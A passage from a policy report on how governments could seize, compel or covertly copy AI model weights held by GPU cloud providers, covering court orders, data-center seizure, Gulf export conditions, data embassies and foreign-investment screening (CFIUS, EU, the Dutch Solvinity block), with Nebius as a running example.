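Allies compete economically, though. France's Internal Security Code allows its intelligence services to use surveillance for reasons that include the country's major economic, industrial and scientific interests. US policy bars collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but allows collecting them to protect national security. A government that regards advanced AI as a military technology could use that exception to justify collecting a rival's weights.

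An order can also do harm even when a friendly state follows every rule, because it puts a second copy of the weights on a government system whose security the developer can't check. If the state requires a permanent means of access, other states might find it. In 2024, US officials said Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies, and the hackers reportedly reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

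### Whether a company can refuse

A company can refuse an order, but it may face heavy penalties. OVHcloud now faces criminal charges for following French law. Under Section 702, a company that disobeys risks a fine of $250,000 a day, and the surveillance court has 30 days to resolve a challenge, according to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). A large GPU cloud could survive the fine, which adds up to about $91 million a year, although a court can increase the pressure.

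Companies probably can't refuse to comply just because the law has expired. In 2008 the surveillance court ruled that it could still compel a provider, Yahoo, to obey an order issued under a law that had since expired. But according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, argued in November 2026 for a quick renewal so that internet companies would not refuse to comply. He also said that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

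A company can refuse an order more easily if it has few staff or assets in the country that issues it. Telegram, a messaging service based outside Russia, refused to give the FSB its encryption keys. Russia fined it and tried to block it in 2018, then lifted the ban two years later. Refusing would have been riskier for a provider with a data center or hundreds of employees in Russia.

Companies can also delay disclosure by contesting an order. Microsoft resisted the warrant for its Dublin emails for more than four years, until Congress changed the law. A developer can require its provider by contract to challenge any order for its weights, to disclose no more than the law demands and to notify the developer as soon as it legally can. The contract can't override a valid order, but it bars the provider from handing over files voluntarily.

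An individual engineer will find a state's order much harder to refuse than a company with lawyers and money for fines. The engineer may face prison, and a secrecy rule may forbid them from telling their employer about the order. A provider that wants to resist a state's orders should therefore make sure that no employee living in that state can copy the weights alone.

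## Data centers in several countries: seizure, covert access and host-state agreements

Police can enter a data center in their country even if no employee there can copy model weights alone. A production order depends on the company's cooperation, but a state can also enter a data center on its territory by force or in secret. Every country where a copy of the weights is stored has this power, so a developer needs to know where all the copies are.

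### What a state can do to machines on its territory

A search warrant usually lets police remove machines or copy them on the spot. Well-prepared officers try to copy a machine while it is running, because its disks may be encrypted. Police have devices that keep a desktop computer powered while they move it, but a server with eight GPUs draws around ten kilowatts, so officers would probably have to work on it in the data hall with an engineer's help.

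A state can also take over the whole site. Requisition gives it temporary use of private property, usually in an emergency, while nationalization makes it the owner. In July 2023, Russia put the local businesses of the food company Danone and the brewer Carlsberg under state management by decree. If a state took over a data center this way, the new managers could keep the servers running and tell local staff to open them.

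Covert entry to a data center is easier with help from the landlord or the guards. An intelligence officer could then attach a device to a running server during what looks like maintenance. A contractor placed by an intelligence service can do the same with a valid badge. Data centers need electricians, cooling engineers and guards, and the state may license the firms that supply them.

A state can get data without entering a data center by tapping the cables that serve it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that American and British intelligence agencies had tapped the private links that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their own data centers. Google then sped up its plans to encrypt the traffic between its data centers.

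A state can also put pressure on a data center through its power supply and permits. The news outlet Floodlight reported that at least 45 gas generators were running without permits at Nebius's rented site in Vineland, New Jersey. Regulators fined the facility $1.1 million, according to UA.News. Nothing suggests that New Jersey wanted anything except compliance, but a less scrupulous government could offer to overlook such a violation in exchange for access.

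| Method | Could the state take weights unnoticed? | Would shutdown or wiping come in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Police seizure | Not by the staff on site, though police may forbid them to tell customers | Often, if the machines shut down before officers can copy their memory |
| Requisition or nationalization | No | Probably, if there is some warning and the keys are abroad |
| Covert entry | Yes, especially if the guards help | No, because nobody knows to start it |
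| Cable interception | Yes, if the traffic is unencrypted or the state can break the encryption | No, because the state already has its copy |
| Placed contractor | Yes | Only if monitoring catches the tampering early |
| Power and permits | The provider notices the pressure, but the customer may never learn of a secret concession | Yes, if the provider refuses, but not if it gives in |

Overwriting a large hard disk can take most of a day, but destroying its encryption key takes seconds and makes the stored files unreadable. Weights already loaded into a GPU stay usable until the machine shuts down or clears its memory. A provider can automate the shutdown by making servers turn off unless they receive a signal from a system in another country every few minutes, though an ordinary network fault would then also stop the service. Automation also avoids relying on staff to wipe machines after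 the police arrive, which may be a crime.

### How copies cross borders

Developers and providers copy weights between countries for ordinary reasons. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model from which work can resume after a failure. Hourly checkpoints over a 30-day run produce 720 copies if nobody deletes the old ones. The developer may back up the best checkpoints in another region in case of a fire or flood.

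Each inference replica, a running copy of the model that answers users, needs the full set of weights. Developers put replicas near their users to reduce delays. Failover adds more copies because a standby site can take over quickly only if it already has the weights.

The war between the United States and Iran has shown why developers want copies of their models abroad. Strikes in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon Web Services' data-center zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In September, Amazon said it could not restore access to data that customers had stored only in one of its UAE zones, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). A developer with a second copy in Europe would have kept its model but also given another state physical access to it.

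Routine copying can hide the theft of a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Sending it takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link and 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If a provider moves such files between countries every day, one extra transfer is hard to spot unless the monitoring system can check transfers against the copies the customer ordered.

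A contract can pin weights to one country, but a promise to "store" data in Finland may still allow the provider to run the model elsewhere. A stricter contract would:

- name the permitted sites for storage, computation, backups and checkpoints
- ban failover to another country without the developer's written consent
- cover memory dumps, which are copies of a machine's memory that engineers use to diagnose crashes and which may contain weights
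- require the provider to delete old copies and report any transfer.

The developer's own staff can break this arrangement by accident, since starting a replica abroad may take one command. The account settings should therefore block other regions. Pinning also doesn't stop engineers from logging in from abroad.

### Nebius's sites

Nebius shows how many countries can be involved when a developer rents from one company. The table combines Nebius's announcements with press reports up to mid-November 2026. The power figures are planned capacities and do not show how much is running.

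| Country | Operating | Planned or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | First Mäntsälä site, owned | Second Mäntsälä site, 70 MW, and Lappeenranta, 310 MW, both from 2027 and built by Nebius |
| France | Paris, leased from Equinix | 240 MW near Lille, built by Nebius |
| Iceland | Keflavik, 10 MW leased from Verne | None known |
| United Kingdom | Longcross, leased from Ark | Three more sites, including leased space in Harlow and Newport |
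| Estonia | None confirmed | Hüüru, 22 MW leased, due to start in 2026 |
| Israel | Probably one leased site | None known |
| Spain | None known | One site, ownership not stated |
| United States | Vineland, leased from DataOne and partly complete; Kansas City, leased from Patmos and due to open in March 2025 | Owned sites in Pennsylvania, up to 1.2 GW, and Independence, Missouri; a site in Alabama |

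Nebius lists its early leased sites on its website, and ServerNews' *Nebius наращивает мощности в Европе* (2026) adds most of the recent European ones. Israel's inclusion is uncertain because ServerNews mentions existing capacity in the Middle East without naming the site. The list also changes quickly. According to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год* (2026), four more sites began earning revenue in the third quarter, while some leased capacity was delayed until 2027.

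Morningstar's *This European AI Cloud Stock Is Up Over 300% for the Year* estimates that Nebius owns around 75% of its data-center footprint. That figure probably includes unfinished sites, because the first Mäntsälä site was the only owned one that ran throughout 2025, according to Nebius' *2025 Sustainability Report*. For now, customer workloads outside Finland will usually run in buildings that Nebius doesn't own. When Nebius owns a building, no landlord has access to it, but the host state's powers are not limited.

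If a developer trains a model at Mäntsälä, keeps backups in Paris and serves users from Keflavik and Longcross, four states can reach a copy, and three landlords control the buildings outside Finland. Keeping everything at Mäntsälä would reduce this to one state and no landlords, but a fire there could destroy every copy. Once Lappeenranta opens, the developer could keep a distant backup there without adding another country.

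Oninvest's *Bypassing the energy crisis* points out that Lappeenranta is near the Russian border. Russia has no legal power over the site, so its location raises the risk of sabotage more than the risk of theft. A developer worried about both might still prefer Lappeenranta to a site in a country whose police it distrusts.

### American conditions on Gulf data centers

Nebius also plans to rent capacity at Neom in Saudi Arabia. The United States has tried to make such sites safer by attaching conditions to exports of AI chips, but it has published few details.

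In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is to build it, and American companies will help operate it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) reserves the computing power for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers. It also promises stronger checks on customers' identities and measures against diversion, the transfer of chips or computing power to forbidden users. The announcement promotes the campus as a way to serve nearly half the world's population from nearby. American developers who use it to serve those people will have to run copies of their models in Abu Dhabi.

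Some export licenses have also limited who may enter a site. Verdict reported that a license letting Microsoft send chips to the UAE restricted access by people from countries under American arms embargoes or on a Commerce Department list. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Times of AI reported that the approvals required "rigorous security and reporting", but the full terms do not appear to be public.

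G42 said a compliance system it calls the Regulated Technology Environment would govern its chips, in a statement carried by Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42*. After a meeting in March 2026, the US State Department said the system was operational and tied continued chip access to "demonstrable security compliance". G42 and its American partners were still exploring an additional mechanism, a "common operating picture", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

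The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which took effect on July 10, 2026, lets G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42, Emirati government agencies and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. Other companies there still need a license. Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless they become US companies or the Commerce Department renews it.

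The July rule sets no standards for guards, staff vetting or the protection of customers' weights. Earlier approvals came with physical security, cybersecurity and anti-diversion requirements, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Officials can attach such terms to a license. For companies that no longer need one, officials rely heavily on unpublished commitments and the threat of withdrawing approval, although the general bans on dangerous uses and users still apply. Humain still depends on a license that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, the political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM.

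The rule also does not define what becoming a US company means. It could require anything from incorporation in an American state to the sale of a majority stake, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Either change would make it easier for American courts to give G42 orders. But its servers would still be in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati police would have the same physical access to them as before.

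### Whether the Gulf conditions are enough

Critics mainly worry about China. Before Washington approved Microsoft's license, American lawmakers cited G42's extensive business with Chinese firms, some of them linked to the military. They also mentioned its past ties to DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity firm that had faced an espionage investigation, according to GIXtools' *US approves export of AI chips to UAE amid Microsoft-G42 partnership*. Mattone (2026) reported in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that, after the July rule, critics feared the new computing power could be rented to Beijing. Park adds that Abu Dhabi funds still invest in China and that Huawei's cloud has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023.

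Supporters reply that G42 has cut its ties to Huawei and that the United States can check what happens to the chips. The Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against smuggling. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had to meet "very strict conditions" for its approvals, according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, called the UAE and G42 critical partners, according to a G42 press release (2026). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has promised to match what the company builds at home with construction in the United States.

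The supporters have a fairly strong case on smuggling, because inspectors can count chips. Inspectors would find it harder to tell whether a customer is a front for a Chinese company, so catching fronts depends on the identity checks. But both sides mostly argue about who uses the chips, and keeping Chinese customers out would not stop an Emirati agency from sending a technician to an American developer's server.

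The UAE would risk a great deal by doing so, since its AI industry depends on American chips. That risk deters the Emirati authorities only if they expect the theft to be discovered. Neither government appears to have published an independent audit of G42's compliance system, so outsiders can't judge how likely discovery is.

American approval is also imperfect evidence that a site is secure, because the US government had other reasons to grant it. The July rule cites Emirati investment in the United States and help during the war with Iran. EnterpriseAM reported that Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether an Abu Dhabi company's purchase of 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture influenced the chip approvals. These questions about motives do not show that the security terms are weak.

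### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center in one country that operates under another country's law and control. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to set up the first one in 2017, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Estonia has kept copies of core government databases in Luxembourg since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter the data center without Estonian permission. Monaco made a similar agreement in 2021.

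Gulf states want to offer this protection to foreign customers. A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign parties keep data in Bahrain under their home country's rules, but each provider needs approval. In January 2026 Bahrain's finance minister said it was still the only country with such a law (Arab News, *Bahrain still the only country with a ‘Data Embassy’ law*, 2026). The UAE has made data-embassy agreements with France and Italy, Computer Weekly reported, but no facility under them is publicly known.

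Saudi Arabia's proposal is broader but not yet law. In April 2025 its communications regulator opened a consultation on a Global AI Hub Law, which would create three types of hub (Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*, 2025). One type, the private hub, would operate exclusively under a guest country's laws. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital Embassies Get a Global Rulebook in WEF and Bain White Paper* still described the law as a draft in 2026, so a developer can't rely on it at Neom.

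These arrangements could stop a host state from lawfully demanding weights, but the guest state's courts could still demand them. They also depend on the host keeping its promise. Jesse Marks, who runs a research and advisory firm, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data center can in theory see what runs inside it. A host that breaks the agreement would face a diplomatic dispute, which matters more if the guest is a powerful state than a startup with no government behind it.

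A data-embassy law also binds only the host country, not other countries that might attack the data center. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain because the site helped provide intelligence to the US military.

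## How governments review foreign investment in GPU clouds

Governments can also act before a foreign company gains power over a data center. Many countries let officials review foreign investments and block those that threaten national security. In the United States, this is the job of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which brings together nine departments and offices under the Treasury secretary. CFIUS reviews transactions and does not license or inspect cloud providers in general. A foreign company that buys an American GPU cloud may therefore face months of questions that it might have avoided by building an identical business from scratch.

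### Which deals CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an existing US business, whatever the business does. Control means the power to decide a company's important matters, and an investor can have it without a majority. The Treasury Department's *Transactions that are covered control transactions* gives examples using invented companies. A foreign buyer of all the shares gains control even if it keeps the American directors, because it could replace them. A buyer of half the shares gains control if important decisions need more than half the votes, even if it promises not to vote for ten years. An investor with a 9% stake also has control if a contract gives it power over important matters. Some commenters complained that this threshold was low enough to discourage investment, but the government kept it, according to the Treasury Department's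 *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020).

For smaller stakes, CFIUS has jurisdiction only if the company is in a sensitive category and the investor gains a board seat, the right to observe board meetings, access to nonpublic technical information, or a say in certain important decisions. A 4% stake can therefore qualify if a side agreement gives the investor an observer's seat, while a passive investor's purchase of 7% on the stock market does not.

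CFIUS does not normally review a foreign bank's loan, even if the borrower pledges its GPUs as security. It would consider a review if a default were about to give the bank control.

Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from the rules on minority stakes. Dutch investors are not.

### When a GPU cloud counts as sensitive

The sensitive companies are called TID US businesses, for technology, infrastructure and data.

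A company qualifies by its technology if it makes, designs, tests or develops a "critical technology", a term that covers many items under US export controls. In one official example, reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, a manufacturer buys a critical component and only checks that it fits its own product, which does not count as testing. By that reasoning, buying controlled GPUs and renting them out would not make a GPU cloud sensitive. But export controls also cover some servers built around those GPUs, so an American provider that designs its own servers might qualify.

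The infrastructure category includes a data center if it shares a site with a submarine cable's landing or termination station, according to ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns*. Most GPU data centers are not at such sites.

The data category covers sensitive personal data about US citizens. In another official example, a medical device company pays a second company to collect and store information about five million patients, and both companies qualify. A GPU cloud that stores a hospital chain's patient records could also qualify, although data that the provider can't decrypt generally doesn't count.

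None of the three categories mentions hosted model weights. Storing a customer's model is different from developing it, so a provider could hold several companies' most valuable models without clearly being a TID business. A foreign fund might then be able to buy a small stake with an observer's seat without CFIUS having jurisdiction to review the deal. *CFIUS at 50* (2026), by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, predicts that CFIUS will presume investments in data-center capacity and hosting companies to be sensitive, and will closely examine minority stakes that come with access to system architecture. That prediction doesn't change which investments CFIUS can legally review.

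TID status also determines when investors have to file. Most filings are voluntary, but two kinds of deal need one at least 30 days before closing:

- An investor in which a foreign government holds at least 49% acquires 25% or more of the votes in a TID business.
- A foreign investor gains control or special rights in a TID business whose critical technology would need an export authorization to go to that investor or its main owners.

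The rule on state investors, published in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, excludes the governments of certain close allies. For other deals, whether an investor must file can depend on unpublished details. Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund that invested in Crusoe, would have to file under that rule only if it acquired a quarter of the votes and Crusoe were a TID business. The penalty for not filing can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher.

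### A case from filing to decision

A foreign investment group that agrees to buy an American GPU cloud running managed clusters for AI developers has a reason to file with CFIUS even if it doesn't have to. A deal that CFIUS clears gets "safe harbor", which means the government will not normally review it again. Without that protection, CFIUS can open a case years after the purchase.

The buyer can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice. A deal involving AI customers and a foreign group would probably need a notice, and this is how long it could take:

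| Stage | Maximum length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 45 days | CFIUS studies the deal, and the intelligence community assesses the buyer |
| Investigation | 45 days | CFIUS looks further into unresolved risks and negotiates conditions |
| Extension | 15 days | CFIUS gets more time in extraordinary circumstances |
| Presidential decision | 15 days | The president allows, suspends or prohibits the deal |

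These stages add up to 120 days, but the companies can withdraw the notice and file again, which restarts the clock. Kirkland & Ellis reports that companies withdrew 61 of 207 notices in 2025 and refiled 51 of those 61. Lapses in government funding stopped the clock for more than 120 days in total. If those days are not counted, CFIUS cleared 67% of cases in the first stage.

CFIUS then has to weigh the threat, the vulnerability and the consequence. The threat is the buyer's intent and capability to harm national security, which in this example depends on which states have power over the buyer. The vulnerability is the weakness of the American business, in this case the provider's ability to read its customers' model weights. The consequence is the harm that could follow, which here could be a hostile military getting a leading AI model. CFIUS needs credible evidence of the risk but doesn't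 have to show that the buyer has ever stolen anything.

If conditions could remove the risk, CFIUS can write them into a binding mitigation agreement. In July 2026 it published a matrix of common risks with sample remedies, including outside monitors, source code reviews, supplier vetting, and limits on physical and remote access to systems. Several of these would protect hosted model weights directly. CFIUS can also bar certain categories of people from particular jobs, require approval before foreign nationals visit, or use a proxy agreement to keep the foreign owner out of management.

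By law, the government must be able to verify compliance with these conditions. Access logs can show whether the buyer's staff have used the control plane, as long as the buyer can't alter the logs, but nobody can verify a promise that no engineer will ever give in to a threat.

CFIUS enforcement was light in 2025. At the end of the year, the committee was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and sets of conditions, but it had made only 40 site visits, down from 79 in 2024, and it reported no penalties. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis thinks the funding lapses explain the drop in visits better than any change of policy.

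### Prohibition and forced sale

If CFIUS finds no adequate conditions for approving a deal, or the companies reject the conditions it proposes, the companies usually abandon the deal before the president has to decide. Companies abandoned seven deals for one of these reasons in 2025. Presidents have prohibited only 11 transactions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), and two of those orders were never enforced. One of these two orders blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, which later went ahead under a security agreement.

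The president can also undo a purchase that has already closed. In January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo, a company under Chinese control, to give up semiconductor assets it had bought from the American firm EMCORE in 2024. The deal was worth only $2.9 million, so even small transactions can be reviewed.

Forced sales can come too late to protect data. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought the American audiovisual equipment maker Jupiter Systems in 2020, and President Trump ordered Suirui to sell it five years later. When Suirui did not comply, the Justice Department sued, and a federal court has granted a preliminary injunction to advance the sale. If Jupiter had been a GPU cloud, Suirui would have had more than five years to copy customers' model weights, and selling the company would not have deleted those copies.

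CFIUS looks for deals that nobody has filed, using intelligence, press reports and tips from the public. In 2025 it found thousands of them, examined 90 closely, opened inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. Outsiders can't tell whether nine was too few, because CFIUS doesn't publish what it learned about the rest.

### The greenfield gap

A greenfield investment is a new business or site that the investor builds itself. CFIUS cannot review it under its power over takeovers, because the investor acquires no existing US business. In the official example, a foreign company arranges its own financing, builds a plant, buys supplies and technology, and hires staff through a new American subsidiary.

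A foreign company that buys an empty warehouse has not bought a US business, but CFIUS can review the deal if the company also takes over the staff, customer list, equipment and management software. A foreign GPU cloud can therefore stay outside CFIUS's jurisdiction over purchases of US businesses if it leases an empty data hall and installs its own servers, but not if it takes over a rival's running data center and its engineers.

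The main exception is real estate, over which CFIUS has a separate power under the Treasury Department's *31 CFR Part 802*. This power covers purchases and leases at certain ports and near listed military and other government sites. "Near" means within a mile for many listed sites, but up to 100 miles for some. Filing under this power is always voluntary.

The best precedent is a cryptocurrency mine, which, like a GPU data center, fills buildings with power-hungry computers. In 2022 MineOne, a company with majority Chinese ownership, bought land in Cheyenne, Wyoming, within a mile of an air force base that operates nuclear missiles. MineOne did not notify CFIUS, which learned of the purchase from a public tip. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne to remove its equipment and sell the land within 120 days. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* concludes that a property deal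 can carry as much risk of a forced sale as the purchase of a sensitive technology company. But the government was concerned that equipment at the site could be used to spy on the base, so a similar mine 300 miles from any listed site would probably have escaped review, whatever data it held.

### Nebius in New Jersey and Missouri

Nebius almost certainly counts as a foreign person because it is a Dutch company controlled by the Volozh family trust. If it bought an American provider, the purchase would therefore be open to review. Its sites in Vineland and Independence look more like greenfield investments than acquisitions.

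In Vineland, New Jersey, Nebius rents capacity from DataOne, a separate company. Renting space and installing servers there would not give Nebius control of DataOne. CFIUS might find that Nebius had control if the contract let it make most of DataOne's business decisions, but the full contract is not public. In Independence, Missouri, Nebius plans to own the site. If it acquired only land and perhaps empty buildings, the purchase falls outside the takeover rules.

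The remaining factor is each site's distance from listed military bases. Independence is home to the US Army's Lake City ammunition plant, so Nebius's position there depends first on whether the plant is on the list and how far it is from Nebius's land. For Vineland, it depends on whether the site is within the range set for any listed base in the region. Even if both sites were close enough, Nebius could legally have built them without filing.

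It is not publicly known whether CFIUS has ever reviewed Nebius. CFIUS must keep even the existence of a filing secret, although the company may disclose it, and only a presidential decision has to be public. The lack of an announcement could therefore mean that CFIUS cleared a filing, made an inquiry and dropped it, or never looked. A developer can ask Nebius directly whether it has filed for each American site and whether it received safe harbor.

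Nebius's American operations are now a US business, so CFIUS could review any sale of the Volozh trust's control to another foreign investor, even if both parties were European. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* describes a similar case, in which CFIUS flagged one German drug company's plan to buy another because the target had American operations and the buyer had a Chinese parent.

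### Changes in American policy since 2025

In February 2025, President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum directing officials to restrict investment from foreign adversaries in strategic industries and make investment from allies easier. It also discouraged open-ended mitigation agreements with investors from adversary countries. Dechert notes that it directs officials to consider wider powers over greenfield investments, but a memorandum cannot create powers that the law does not already provide.

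The Known Investor Program is the fast track promised to allies. Investors that file often would answer detailed questions in advance, so that CFIUS could concentrate on the terms of each new deal. The policy requires them to avoid partnering with US adversaries, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) explains that the proposed entry criteria cover an investor's record with CFIUS and its ties to adversary countries, but don't limit the program to investors from a list of friendly states.

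In September 2026, CFIUS's fast-track program for foreign investors was still a pilot. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge, expected it to go live early in 2027 and said it would not formally change the review timetable, according to The National's *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026). The program would suit a Gulf state fund that buys many American companies better than Nebius, which mostly builds rather than buys. A developer could infer from an investor's place in the program that CFIUS had studied that investor closely, but CFIUS keeps the names of the pilot's participants confidential.

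Congress has considered closing the greenfield gap for some countries. Senator Bernie Moreno's bill would require investors from "foreign countries of concern" to file declarations for new projects, according to congress.wiki's *PROTECT Act of 2025* (2025). The Senate referred it to committee in April 2025. A 2026 House bill would give CFIUS more power over land deals involving foreign adversaries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *CFIUS Expansion Bill Targets Foreign Adversary Purchases of US Agricultural Land*. In late August 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed Chinese investment in new operations among the possible gaps that members of Congress were raising. Neither bill seems aimed at Nebius, a Dutch company with no controlling Russian shareholder, so it could probably keep building even if both passed.

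The Commerce Department can restrict technology from companies controlled by foreign adversaries, even when there is no acquisition. It used that power in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian firm Kaspersky's antivirus software. It also considered special rules for data centers but had not published a draft by June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis.

Some states regulate owners directly. Since July 2026, Florida has barred public electric utilities from knowingly supplying large facilities owned by companies from certain countries of concern, and it presumes that anyone with 25% of the votes has control. Arkansas prohibits certain foreign parties from controlling data centers. These laws can stop a new site as well as a takeover, but they too rely on lists of countries, and the Netherlands is unlikely to be listed.

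### Why Estonia could not screen Nebius

In Europe, national governments screen foreign investments, and the EU coordinates the screening. ERR reported that Estonia's security service was worried about people at Nebius with Russian ties, but that the ordinary screening procedure did not apply because Nebius is registered in the EU.

The exemption follows from the EU's single market, in which a company from one member state may set up in another. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary could not block an EU-registered company, whose ultimate parent was in Bermuda, from buying a gravel producer. The court did not accept that local gravel supplies were important enough to justify the block. A serious security threat might justify one, so Estonia could still try to block an exempt investment, but it would need evidence and a different legal basis, and it would have to expect a court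 challenge.

The exemption makes less sense for a company like Nebius. Its Dutch registration shows where it is legally based and which country's courts can give it orders, but not that Volozh, whose family trust controls the votes, lives in Israel.

In December 2025, negotiators provisionally agreed on a revised EU regulation that would address part of this problem. It would require every member state to screen investments in a common set of sensitive areas, including some AI and semiconductor technologies. It would also cover EU-registered buyers controlled by investors outside the EU. Under such a rule, Estonia could ask whether the Volozh trust makes Nebius a foreign investor.

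That might still not bring the Hüüru site under review. Nebius is renting space there, not buying the landlord, and the mandatory screening appears to cover purchases of companies and stakes and leave greenfield projects to each member state. Estonia might end up with the same gap as the United States. Member states will also have a long transition period before they must apply the rules.

### The Dutch block on Solvinity

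The Netherlands has gone further than Estonia, in a case involving an American buyer. In November 2025 Kyndryl, a large company that runs other organizations' computer systems, agreed to buy the Dutch cloud provider Solvinity for about €100 million. Solvinity hosts DigiD, the system Dutch citizens use to log in to tax, pension and healthcare services, and runs the infrastructure behind the government's portals for messages to citizens and businesses.

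Dutch regulators cleared the deal in February 2026, according to CSIS's *The Kyndryl-Solvinity Case*, but opposition kept growing. A journalist and a privacy group went to court, and parliament recommended moving DigiD away from Solvinity before the takeover. In May the state secretary for the digital economy, Willemijn Aerdts, blocked the purchase on the advice of the Investment Screening Bureau, the Dutch counterpart of CFIUS. It was the first time the bureau's advice had stopped an American acquisition.

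The main worry was that, under the CLOUD Act, an American parent could bring Solvinity's data within reach of US orders even though the servers stayed in the Netherlands. This argument did not require accusing Kyndryl of wrongdoing, because the exposure would come from the ownership itself. Aerdts called the decision "country-neutral, risk-based, and proportionate" and praised American technology companies' contribution to the Dutch economy.

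Critics can fairly say that the decision treats a close ally as a threat because of a power that US courts supervise. CSIS also reports fears of American retaliation. The Dutch government's best answer is that DigiD is unusually hard to replace, and millions of people could lose access to public services if a dispute with the US interrupted it. That gives the state a reason to keep control even if it trusts American judges.

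The case is a useful precedent for GPU clouds because officials treated a parent company's exposure to foreign orders as grounds for blocking a takeover. It would be less persuasive for a provider whose customers are private AI developers, because a developer can move its models to another provider more easily than a country can move its login system. The decision also blocked only one purchase, so Dutch organizations can still rent machines from Microsoft or Amazon, with the same exposure to the CLOUD Act.

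### Events outside a review

Investment review works best when control of a provider is about to change. Officials can then demand the names of the real owners, check them against intelligence that customers never see, and delay the deal until they get answers. They can therefore find a state investor hidden behind several holding companies more reliably than most customers could.

Most events at a provider don't change who owns it. The table shows how CFIUS's rules would apply to events that could affect the model weights it hosts.

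| Event | Can CFIUS review it? |
|---|---|
| A foreign company buys an American GPU cloud | Yes |
| A foreign fund buys 4% of an American GPU cloud and gets a board observer | Only if the provider is a TID business and the fund is not exempt |
| A foreign provider takes over a running US data center with its staff and customers | Yes |
| A foreign provider builds its own US data center | Only if the land is at a covered port or near a listed site |
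| A provider hires an engineer whose parents live in Russia | No, unless a mitigation agreement covers hiring |
| A founder who already controls a provider comes under pressure from a state | No, if no interest or rights change hands |
| An American developer copies its weights to a foreign provider's machines | No |

CFIUS can influence a provider's hiring for years only through a mitigation agreement, which it can impose only if there is a covered transaction. Two providers with the same owners and engineers can therefore operate under very different rules if one bought its American business and the other built its own. The first may need approval before an engineer abroad logs in, while the second can give the same engineer administrator rights immediately.

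Existing owners are even harder to cover. CFIUS would assess a founder's family ties and travel when the founder buys a company, but relatives may later move or governments may change. If a state later threatens the founder's relatives, the company's ownership doesn't change, so nobody has to file anything. A mitigation agreement could require the company to report such a threat, but the company can only do so if the founder tells someone about it.

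Investment law does not apply when a developer puts its model weights on GPUs rented from a foreign provider, because the developer is buying a service without selling any part of its business. Export and data-security rules determine whether it needs the government's permission.

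## Export and data-security rules on foreign nationals' access to weights

American export law applies to a technical file when somebody sends it abroad, and sometimes when a foreign national sees it inside the United States. A developer normally doesn't need a license to upload its model to a data center in Finland, and a provider normally doesn't need one to let a Chinese engineer in California open it, because the US government took model weights off its list of controlled technology in November 2026. Separate rules protect Americans' personal data, and they can apply to the same machines if a developer keeps its training data there.

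### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most commercial goods, software and technology. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. An engineer in Tel Aviv who copies a file from a server in Virginia causes an export to Israel. If the engineer then sends the file to Serbia, that is a reexport.

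A deemed export is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Release means that the foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or code, or receives it in speech or writing. Under this wording, an engineer who could open a file but never does has not received a release, so a company can comply with the deemed-export rule and still have many foreign engineers who could copy a file.

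The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, which is software in the form that a machine runs. It is unclear how model weights should be classified, because people can't read them as they read source code, but they aren't a program either. BIS classified the weights of some models as technology in 2025 but has since withdrawn that classification.

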